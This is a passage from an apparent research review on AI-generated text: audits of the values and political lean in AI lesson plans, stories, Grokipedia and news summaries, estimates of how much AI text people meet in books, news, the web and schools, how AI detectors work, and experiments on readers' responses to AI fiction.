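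The other scheme rates activities on four levels by how they cover the history and experiences of groups such as women, Black Americans and Indigenous people. Of the activities, 94% included none of this content. For example, the plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments that followed the war but left out figures such as Frederick Douglass and Ida B. Wells. Only one activity reached the third level, and none reached the fourth, at which pupils act on a social problem themselves.

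The plans look less uniform when counted by lesson than by activity. Education Week (2025) reports that 23% of Copilot's lessons and 27% of Gemini's included some multicultural content. Trust told the magazine that these figures may be too high for other states, because nearly all of this content appeared in lessons on Massachusetts topics that already called for it. If so, the chatbots were mostly following the state's curriculum when they included multicultural content.

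Trust and colleagues did not code any lesson plans written by teachers. They cite earlier research which found that new teachers often set goals at the lowest level of thinking, and that civics materials on a popular marketplace for lesson plans stressed patriotic symbols and ignored marginalised groups, so a chatbot's plan may be no narrower than the one it replaces. The coding scheme also reflects particular values, and a parent who wants civics to concentrate on shared institutions might think nothing is missing from the chatbot's plans.

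Asking for local content helps only up to a point. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts assessed AI-generated science and arts lessons meant to suit the culture of pupils in the Global South. They valued the local examples and traditional knowledge but found that the lessons still tended to follow standard templates, especially in abstract subjects. Similarly, the Norwegian stories add local details such as fjords to a common structure.

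The political lean of AI-written reference text varies. GPT-4o's history summaries tilt mildly liberal, whereas xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its own model writes, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which xAI's owner, Elon Musk, considers too left-wing. When Grokipedia launched in October 2025, 56% of the articles that *What did Elon change?* (2025) examined were largely derived from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared articles on politics and conspiracy theories and found that Grokipedia mostly describes the same people doing the same things, but in language that moralises more and focuses more on conflict. Earlier research summarised in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that both encyclopedias mostly use left-leaning framing, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently further right.

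Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a text classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence's writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. An article's "lean" is the difference between the two, averaged over its sentences. For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia opens the same sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raised the estimated probability that the writer supported conservatives from almost zero to almost one.

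For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, Koch and Posztos could relate the change in lean to a standard ideology score based on those votes, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative):

$$\text{lean}_{\text{Grokipedia}} - \text{lean}_{\text{Wikipedia}} \approx 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology}$$

An article's political lean rises about twice as steeply with the politician's ideology score on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. For a Republican scoring 0.5, the Grokipedia article leans about 0.18 further right than the Wikipedia one. For a Democrat scoring −0.6, it leans about 0.07 further left, and for a Democrat near −0.3 there is no shift. Koch and Posztos found no extra slant toward Republicans in races where Musk's political group had spent heavily. They suggest the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

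The classifier cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions in more detail. Grokipedia's articles are generally longer, which could affect the ratio, but it was much the same among the pairs of articles closest in length. Whatever the cause, this result is the opposite of the softening in the AI-written stories, so text from language models evidently does not have to be bland.

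### News summaries

A news summary can be compared with the original article, so an audit can measure what the AI system changed. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* examines summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% could not be checked against the article, often because the browser had added background, which tended to be correct.

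The summaries were also calmer than the articles:

| What the article contained | Share of such articles whose summary had less of it | Share of articles without it whose summary had some |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Negative tone | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The browsers seldom added slant, but they kept all of it in about seven in ten slanted articles. Two of the three browsers were nearly as likely to add fear as to reduce it.

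The softening was uneven. On average, 41% of articles that favoured Republicans got a more neutral summary, compared with 23% of articles that criticised them. For Democrats, the two shares were nearly equal. Microsoft Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet toned down similar shares of each. The study's closer reading of examples suggests that the differences may come from how each party's supporters and critics express themselves, since some kinds of wording survive summarising better than others. Whatever the cause, people who read only the summaries see a different political balance from the one in the articles.

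Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated how slanted each text was. Its ratings agreed with people's 80% of the time on a sample of 100 texts. What counts as "neutral" in this audit therefore depends largely on GPT-5.2's ratings.

### Whether flattening is a value choice

Taking the anger out of the news may itself express a value. If a newspaper reports furiously on a factory owner who ignored fire warnings, a calm summary can keep every fact and still leave the reader with less sense that someone did wrong. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* similarly argues that tone and emphasis convey how urgent or important an event is. Some scholars also argue that open partisanship is more honest, because readers can see where the journalist stands.

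There are good reasons to prefer the calm version, since partisan news makes people more hostile to the other side and relentlessly negative news makes many people stop following the news. Much of what the browsers removed was not worth keeping. Their summaries left out the clickbait or sensationalism in 87% of the articles that used it.

Finkley and colleagues' animal stories suggest that checking what a model leaves out when it writes cautiously is more useful than checking whether its text sounds neutral. In those stories, neutral wording removed a far larger share of the female characters than of the male ones. In the news, the browsers toned down a larger share of the articles that favoured Republicans than of those that criticised them. In gpt-4o-mini's stories, caution removed most of the conflict, and with it any suggestion that a community might need to change more than its attitude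 to its own past.

Flattening is a value choice, because a developer could have made the text livelier, angrier or more varied. xAI's encyclopedia, for example, does read differently. Readers lose more from flattening when they have no livelier original to turn to, as when a child hears an AI-written bedtime story, than when they can scroll down from a browser's summary to the article.

### The open web

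All these audits cover either text that researchers requested or a single product. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether the web as a whole has changed. They took 33 monthly samples of newly published websites from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025. They selected the longest paragraph on each page and, if it was in English and had at least 100 words, ran it through an AI detector, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

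They then tested six common fears about AI text. For each, they chose a measurable sign, such as the share of pages with a positive tone, and calculated whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text from month to month. They also surveyed about 300 American adults on each fear.

| Fear | Adults who agreed | Correlation with the AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 61% | 0.47 | Yes |
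| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | 72% | 0.56 | Yes |
| False statements are more common | 75% | −0.19 | No |
| Articles link to fewer outside sources | 70% | −0.12 | No |
| Text is longer but says less | 61% | −0.02 | No |
| Individual writing styles are disappearing | 83% | 0.24 | No |

The 75% for false statements may be a misprint, since the published shares for that question add up to 110%.

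The two fears that the evidence supported match the findings of the smaller audits. Pages that the detector attributed to AI scored about twice as high for positive tone as other pages (0.70 against 0.34). They were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning (a cosine similarity of 0.070 against 0.053), though both figures are very low because two random web pages have little in common.

The design is correlational, and its main weakness is that the AI share rose for almost the whole period. Anything else that rose or fell steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with it, even if AI didn't cause it. For instance, the web may have gained more shops and marketing pages, which are cheerful whoever writes them. Comparing AI-written pages with other pages avoids the problem of time, but the kind of page could still explain the difference, because companies may use AI most for shops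 and marketing. A stronger test would compare pages of the same kind, or the same websites before and after they adopted AI.

The four negative results are not strong evidence either. With 33 monthly points, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so a modest loss of individual style could easily have gone undetected. The measure of style was also crude, because it only compared which three-character sequences two texts shared. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing, but this goes beyond their data, since pages can be similar in topic without expressing the same opinions.

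### From the page to the reader

An audit's results depend on the model and prompt used. In the animal stories, 40% of GPT-4o's characters were male, compared with 65% for GPT-5.1, a later model from the same company, and 12% for the open model OLMo 3. When Rettberg and Wigers dropped the word "potential" from their prompt, the model usually answered in the country's own language instead of English. They also note that a writer who develops a story in conversation with a model can get far more interesting results than a one-line prompt produces. Audits mostly show what people get when they give a short prompt and accept the first answer, which is probably common among busy teachers and parents but less so among novelists.

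Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Trust and colleagues' lesson plans are from August 2024, when Gemini would not write about elections at all, and gpt-4o-mini wrote its small-town stories in January 2025. Researchers would need to repeat both tests to know whether the results hold for current models. Koch and Posztos did repeat their measurement, in February and November 2026, and the shift in Republican biographies was almost identical both times, even though xAI seems to have partly rewritten Grokipedia in between.

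No audit measures whether these texts change readers' values. The people who preferred GPT-4o's morals may have soon forgotten them, and a child may pay more attention to a story's plot than to its lesson. Even three years of study may not persuade students, as with the environmental lessons in China's politics textbooks.

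## How much AI-written fiction, news and teaching material people meet

The number of AI-written texts is a poor measure of how many people read them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a romance author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages about 250 copies per novel, and sales don't measure how many buyers finished the books.

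Most published figures measure what people and companies produce, such as Hart's 200 novels. A few measure what people buy or see on a screen. Hardly any measure what people read attentively, which probably matters most for their values.

### How AI detectors work

Few authors and publishers disclose that they used AI, so most of these figures come from AI detectors. One common type is a classifier, which learns from examples labelled as human or AI and then scores new text, often from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Pangram, the commercial detector behind several of the studies below, is one. Another type needs no labelled examples. Binoculars, for instance, uses two language models to measure how unlikely a text's words are, relative to how unlikely each model's predictions are according to the other. AI text tends to be more predictable, because language models favour likely words.

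By late 2026, general-purpose chatbots could identify AI-written text as well as specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked separately who had the ideas and who wrote the words. The table shows how often three systems correctly identified who wrote the words in a sample of 860 documents. ProseLens is another trained detector.

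| Origin of the document | Claude Fable 5.2 | Pangram 4.1 | ProseLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's ideas and words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI's ideas, a person's words | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| AI's ideas and words | 96.5% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| A person's ideas, which AI wrote up or polished | 81.2% | not scored | 48.2% |

In a larger set of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none as AI-written and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One of the study's authors works for Pangram, but the results do not favour the company's product over the chatbots.

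The last row is much worse partly because people disagree about how much AI editing makes a text count as AI. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a human-written essay as AI prose even if a chatbot changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on those documents. Both definitions are defensible, but they can produce very different totals for the same essays.

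AI editing is also harder to detect than AI writing. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), all three classifiers distinguished human text from fully AI-generated text at least 92.8% of the time. One was only 69.8% accurate when the AI had edited a person's text. The other two did better on that task, but often confused edited text with generated text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing by humans, which raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered them from others. Detectors seem to respond partly to how polished a text is. The label "mixed" is therefore less reliable than the label "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found a much higher false-positive rate when "mixed" counted as a detection.

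Researchers can correct a total for these errors if they know how common they are. Suppose a detector flags a share $f$ of all texts, catches a share $s$ of the AI texts and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the human ones. The true share of AI texts is then

$$p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

The free version of Pangram catches about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text and wrongly flags about 4.5% of human-written English web pages. If it flagged 20% of a sample of pages, the true share would be about 23%, because it would miss more AI pages than it wrongly flagged human ones. The accuracy of this correction depends on the two error rates, which vary a lot with the material. In one web study, the detector was set to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it wrongly flagged more than four times that share of real web pages in English.

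### Books

Chakrabarty and colleagues have the best data on whether people buy AI-written fiction. They ran the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published and released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, through the AI-text detector Pangram, and matched each book to its daily sales. They counted a book as having "substantial AI text" if Pangram labelled more than 25% of its passages as something other than human-written. None of the books included a disclosure about whether they contained AI text.

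| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None detected | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25% of passages) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The sales figures cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days. Dividing each group's share of sales by its share of titles shows that the average book with substantial AI text sold a little over half as many copies as the average book with none. Using the share of titles to estimate the share of reading would therefore give a figure about two-thirds too high. The error would be larger among bestsellers, because books with substantial AI text made up only 10% of the top 5% by early sales.

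The gap between AI's share of titles and its share of reading is probably larger than the sample shows, because before sampling the researchers excluded every title whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million. Those books have practically no readers. If AI-written books are more common among them, as seems likely, AI's share of all titles on offer is above 20%, but the excluded books add almost nothing to its share of reading.

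By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text had about 20% of the sample's sales, up from almost none in early 2023. This doesn't show that AI books now sell as well as others, even though they also make up 20% of titles in the table. The table covers more than three years of releases, while the sales figure covers a single quarter, when AI books made up more of the catalogue. But the difference in revenue per book has narrowed, and some AI books have sold many copies. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 in a year.

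The supply of books grew much faster than the demand. AI can increase the number of novels without increasing the time people have to read them. By early 2026, the sample's cumulative catalogue was 38 times its size in early 2023, but quarterly sales had grown only about sevenfold.

These figures depend on the cutoff for counting a book as AI-written. If more than half of a book's passages must be flagged, the share of titles falls to 15.0% and the share of sales to 7.9%. The data cover self-published genre fiction, mostly romance, on one site. They also combine purchases with borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, and do not show whether anyone finished a book. Traditional publishers may publish far less AI-written fiction, although Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated.

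In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction, and found that only 4.4% expressed suspicion that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Nobody checked which of the books contained AI text, so the reviews cannot be used to estimate how often readers fail to notice it.

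### Stories made to order

Some readers ask a chatbot for the story they want instead of buying a book. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, whose users agreed to let researchers publish their chats. They used a language model to identify requests for fiction in the 573,453 English conversations, and its answers closely matched their own reading of 300 examples. It found such requests in 195,271 conversations, or 34%. About half of those involved fan fiction, which borrows characters from existing stories, and about a quarter were sexually explicit.

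Among the users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of conversations overall, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user. The lower figure is closer to what a typical user wanted.

The heaviest users often ask for the same story again and again. Gupta and colleagues call them "infinite story demanders". One user made more than 30 similar requests about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage. Between versions, the user changed details such as the school Meredith attends and added that her companion's father is the murderer. On Reddit, a fan-fiction writer complained that a devoted reader had been pasting each new chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one rather than wait two weeks for the real one.

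Such a reader is partly an author, which changes how the story might affect their values. Someone who asks for a heroine who defies her parents presumably likes that idea already. The story is more likely to strengthen a value than to introduce one, although the model still fills in whatever the request leaves open. WildChat users also tended to write long, specific prompts, unlike the one-line prompts in most audits of AI fiction. Gupta and colleagues worry more that the reader no longer encounters what another person has imagined. They describe a "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs and consumes fiction in a closed loop with a machine.

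We cannot use WildChat to estimate how common any of this is. Its roughly 10,000 English-speaking users found the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they probably know more about technology than most people. The service was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people in countries without ChatGPT and people who wanted to write things they would not want linked to their name. The models are also several generations old. The logs record what people requested, but not whether they read the results closely, skimmed them for a game they were planning or shared them with friends. There is no comparable public data from Character.AI, where more than 20 million monthly users, mostly in their twenties or younger, chat with fictional characters.

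### News

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The AI detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, about 9% in total. The researchers checked 100 of the articles labelled AI-generated and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

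This figure also overstates how much AI text people read. The researchers took up to 50 recent articles at a time from each paper, regardless of its readership, and small papers use AI more. At papers with a circulation above 100,000, 1.7% of articles contained AI text, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. If large papers accounted for half of all newspaper reading, about 5.5% of the articles people read would contain AI text.

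AI use also varied by subject. It was highest in weather reports (27.7%), which are unlikely to affect readers' values, and much lower in stories about war (4.3%), crime and justice (5.2%) and religion (5.3%). At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, 4.5% of opinion pieces contained AI text, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates wrote some of these opinion pieces. Because the pieces argue for a view under a well-known name, they may influence readers more than a larger number of weather reports would. But most of them mixed human and AI text, so a person may have decided what to argue and used AI for the wording.

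Spanish-speaking Americans probably see more AI-written news than English speakers do. The detector Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, as AI-written, compared with 8% of those in English. Machine translation could explain part of the difference, though in a small check by Russell and colleagues, the detector still recognised human-written articles as human after translation.

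Three of the study's authors work for Pangram. A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels in a sample but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels, so the true share could be somewhat lower than 9%. In the version published in July 2026, Russell and colleagues added a fact-check, which found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain made-up claims. In June 2026, the project's website announced newer articles and a rescoring of the whole collection with a later version of Pangram (AI News Audit, *Updates*, 2026). It gave no new overall share, so the 9% still describes the summer of 2025.

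*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey by the Reuters Institute, found that 10% of people also get news from a chatbot every week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. But only 1% call AI their main source of news. Most weekly users follow the news closely, so they often see other versions of an event besides the chatbot's.

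Many people who get news from chatbots also use them to interpret it. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. This last use may matter more than the number of stories chatbots deliver, because it can influence which other sources people believe. People who use chatbots for news are also more likely to trust them for it (44%) than people who don't (17%), though the survey cannot show whether use leads to trust or the reverse.

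The survey covered separate chatbot services, so it leaves out the AI summaries at the top of search results, which people see without asking for them. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. Few other figures here record what people had on their screens, and this one suggests that search summaries reach far more people than AI novels or chatbot news do. However, browsing records cannot show whether people read the summaries or scrolled past them.

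### The web

Estimates for the web as a whole range from a tenth of pages to a half, mainly because researchers count different pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the free version of Pangram, an AI detector, to check 10,000 English-language pages that the web archive Common Crawl collected in July 2026. Pangram detected significant signs of AI in 10% of them. But many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%.

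The second figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that software can read. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, points out that these pages are not a random sample. News sites and company blogs are more likely to date their pages than hobbyists are. However, the figure matches Dolezal and colleagues' estimate for new websites, which came from a different archive.

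Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and much the same detector, but got a far higher estimate. They scored 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detector's errors, much as in the formula above. They estimated false alarms using pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. They put the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at 24% in August 2026, and at 32.8% among English-language pages. The news site Axios reports a third estimate, from the company Graphite, in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

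| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, old and new | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages since ChatGPT | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, English only | 32.8% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | About half, mainly AI-written |

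The 10% and 32.8% figures are the most comparable, since both cover old and new pages in English. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting the share of flagged pages without correcting for detector errors, but these errors alone probably do not explain the difference. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages to turn a true share of 32.8% into 10%. The benchmarks suggest that it misses fewer than 30%, though Pew used a different threshold.

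Much of the remaining difference between the two studies may come from short pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up 42% of the archive. Pew doesn't mention such a limit in its methodology. If those short pages contain almost no AI text, including them would lower Visokay and colleagues' estimate from 32.8% to about 19%. Correcting Pew's 10% with the benchmark error rates raises it to about 13%. These rough calculations bring the two estimates much closer together.

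The higher estimate also has a weakness, which is that it depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written, so Visokay and colleagues used benchmarks, some of which use models from 2023, to estimate the share of AI text that their detector catches. The result would have been about a fifth lower if they had kept the benchmarks that overlap with the detector's training examples. They had good reason to drop those, but the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Their second detector, Binoculars, was hardly better than chance on web pages, so it provides little independent support.

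Graphite finds that AI's share of new articles has stayed at around half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that AI text has been spreading faster since then, by about 8 percentage points a year. These findings can both be true, because if half of all new pages are AI-written, the share among all existing pages will keep rising toward half as new pages are added.

How much AI text people read depends on which sites they visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other important sites link to them. In the least-linked group, which contains 90% of sites, including those of dog-walking services and pizza restaurants, 27.5% of pages had AI text. In the most-linked group, which includes Yahoo, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages did, and on American government (.gov) and university (.edu) sites about 6% did. Someone who followed links at random would spend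 about 30% of the time on the most-linked sites, which hold only about 4% of the pages. People do not browse at random, but they probably favour well-known sites too, so AI text is likely to make up less than 24% of what they read on the web.

Common Crawl also leaves out most of what people read on their phones. It cannot reach apps or pages behind a login, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts, so none of these web estimates applies to social media posts.

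### Schools

There are figures for how many teachers use AI, but not for how much AI-written material their pupils see. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 60% of American public-school teachers had used an AI tool for work during the past school year, and about three in ten used one every week. The share who make teaching material with AI must be lower than 60%, since some teachers use it only for other work, such as emails to parents. The 60% also includes both teachers who generate one quiz a year and those who generate every worksheet. A lesson plan like those that Trust and colleagues audited is written for the teacher, who may change much of it before using it in class.

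A government can put the same AI tool in every classroom, but pupils may still read little AI-written material. South Korea introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computer science in March 2025. Publishers produced the lessons, and the AI mainly adapted exercises to each pupil, so the books were less AI-written than their name suggests. Teachers and parents objected, and in August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified the books from official textbooks to supplementary material. Many schools then stopped using them.

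In December 2025, El Salvador's government and xAI announced that they would bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The plan would expose pupils to much more AI-written text. Grok composes its answers on the spot, so no publisher or ministry can check them in advance as they would a textbook. But the target only counts pupils with access, who may use Grok every day or never.

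No figure exists for how much AI-written text pupils read in any country. To get one, researchers would have to collect everything a sample of classes reads over several weeks, including handouts and chatbot answers. AI detectors would be of limited help, because many worksheets are too short to classify and teachers often rewrite what the AI gave them. The researchers would therefore also need to ask teachers how they made each worksheet.

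## Experiments with AI-written fiction

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read an AI-written or a human-written story, or the same story under different authors' names, and compare their responses. People who buy a self-published novel, by contrast, choose it themselves and usually aren't told whether AI wrote part of it. Most of the researchers ask how readers experienced the story rather than what they came to value, so the experiments mainly test whether AI fiction can do what a story must do to persuade.

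### How a story persuades

People reading an opinion column know that the writer wants to convince them, so they look for weak points, which psychologists call counter-arguing. People reading a novel are usually thinking about the story, and the more attention, imagination and feeling they give it, the less they have left for objections. Researchers call this absorption narrative transportation and measure it by asking readers to rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", typically from 1 to 7. *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) cites earlier research in which more absorbed readers were also more persuaded.

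A second route is identification, in which a reader takes on a character's point of view. If a daughter narrates how she left her village against her father's wishes, a reader who normally puts family duty first may still want her to get away, and may judge the father as she does. Some of that judgement could remain after the story ends. If the father told the same story, the reader might side with him. The values a story conveys therefore depend on who tells it as well as how it ends.

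AI fiction could fail to persuade because the writing is too bland to absorb readers, or because readers engage less when they know that AI wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel expected readers to engage less because people tend to believe that AI can plan but cannot feel, and may therefore doubt that it can write truthfully about heartbreak. Researchers have to vary the text and the stated author separately to tell the two explanations apart.

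### ChatGPT's versions of persuasive stories

Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu ran early experiments with AI-written fiction in *Can AI tell good stories?* (2024). They took human-written stories from published persuasion studies and had ChatGPT write its own versions from the descriptions and materials in those studies. They then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data. The experiments had more than 2,000 participants in total, according to an article the two wrote for the Indian magazine Down To Earth. They told some readers of each version who had really written it and told others the wrong author.

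Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality* gives the results for the text itself:

| ChatGPT's version compared with the human one | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Similar | Lower | Similar |
| Counter-arguing | Lower | Similar | Lower |

The AI stories were less absorbing than the human versions in only one of the three experiments, though most press coverage described them that way. In the other two, readers were about as absorbed by the AI version and argued back less. This doesn't quite fit the theory that people argue less because they are more absorbed. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's fluent and logical writing made the events believable. If so, an AI story may persuade people who are not especially absorbed by it, because they find little to disagree with.

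Labelling a story as AI-written had a more consistent effect. People who believed that AI had written a story were less absorbed in it, argued against it more and agreed less with what it implied. They also rated it poorly whether or not AI had written it, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Chu told Live Science that readers of labelled stories questioned the content more (*We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated*).

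Chu and Liu measured persuasion by "story-consistent beliefs", meaning agreement with the particular claims a story supports. After a pro-vaccination story, for example, one such belief would be that vaccines are worth having. These are views on the story's subject rather than values. Participants generally found the AI stories as persuasive as the human ones, but that comparison alone cannot show how much either version changed participants' beliefs. In Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis, human-written stories had an average effect on attitudes of about d = 0.39.

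### Unlabelled stories by people and machines

Chu and Liu used only three ChatGPT stories, so their results could reflect the quirks of those stories. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used 100 stories by ChatGPT and 100 by students. The researchers asked 100 German students to each write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different subject, such as "a creative saleswoman". The students had 50 minutes and no internet connection. In September 2023, the researchers gave the same 100 tasks to ChatGPT, which was then running on GPT-3.5. Two months later, 380 people each read one randomly chosen story, and the researchers did not mention AI until the end.

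| Rating from 1 to 7 | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (such as finding the story thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in transportation was statistically significant. Its effect size was d = 0.21, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.41, so the difference could be trivially small. Even so, stories by a model now several generations old entertained people as well as stories by students did.

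The most likely reason ChatGPT's stories absorbed readers less is that they used fewer personal pronouns, which is also relevant to how much readers identify with characters. Words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' stories but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's, which suggests that the model rarely used a first-person narrator. Stories with more personal pronouns of any kind absorbed readers more, and this accounted statistically for most of the gap. Appel and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the pronouns in a story, and stories with many pronouns may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, users can easily fix the weakness by asking for a first-person narrator.

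ChatGPT's stories also contained more positive emotion words than the students' stories (5.5% of words against 3.6%). This matches the cheerfulness that audits have found in AI text, but the share of positive words had no clear relationship with how absorbed readers were.

In a more recent study, readers preferred the AI stories. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) had 1,682 adults read a short story and rate its quality and how absorbing it was. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each person read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, and the researchers sometimes misstated who had written the story. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, as Il Foglio reports in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Ratings of the AI stories were another 3% higher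 when readers believed a person had written them.

With only three human and three AI stories, one weak human story could account for much of the difference. More readers would make the scores of those six stories more precise, but would not show whether AI stories in general are better. Appel and colleagues' 200 stories are a much better sample of what people and a model produce, but the human writers were students and the model was GPT-3.5. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary readers find short AI fiction roughly as good as competent human fiction, and perhaps better when a newer model writes it.

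The results of other comparisons vary with the genre and the judges. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green, in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence (2025) posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by ChatGPT and some by published authors. An AI story received the highest rating, and the AI stories also had the higher average. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted. Lawrence calls the test unscientific, and the voters knew they were looking for AI.

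Readers with more expertise seem harder to please. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos asked 58 people with a background in creative writing to rank different endings to 25 Japanese stories. The participants ranked endings written by a person and an AI together first, and endings the AI wrote without detailed guidance last.

Weisberg thinks that AI stories do well partly because they are clear and easy to follow. In press comments reposted by Memnochian, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, Weisberg adds that the AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human ones left readers to infer them. Wu and Piper saw the same tendency when they asked models for the morals of novels. How this affects persuasion is hard to predict, because readers are less likely to miss a stated theme but can also more easily recognise it as a lesson and reject it.

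### The same story under another name

Messingschlager and Appel isolated the effect of the AI label by using only human-written stories. In their first experiment, 325 German speakers read a scene of about 350 words, either a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Beforehand, half read a short introduction to AI that writes stories, and the other half read a line about an invented author, Mika J. Baker. Those who believed AI had written the scene scored 4.35 for transportation (absorption in the story), compared with 4.91 for the others (d = 0.45).

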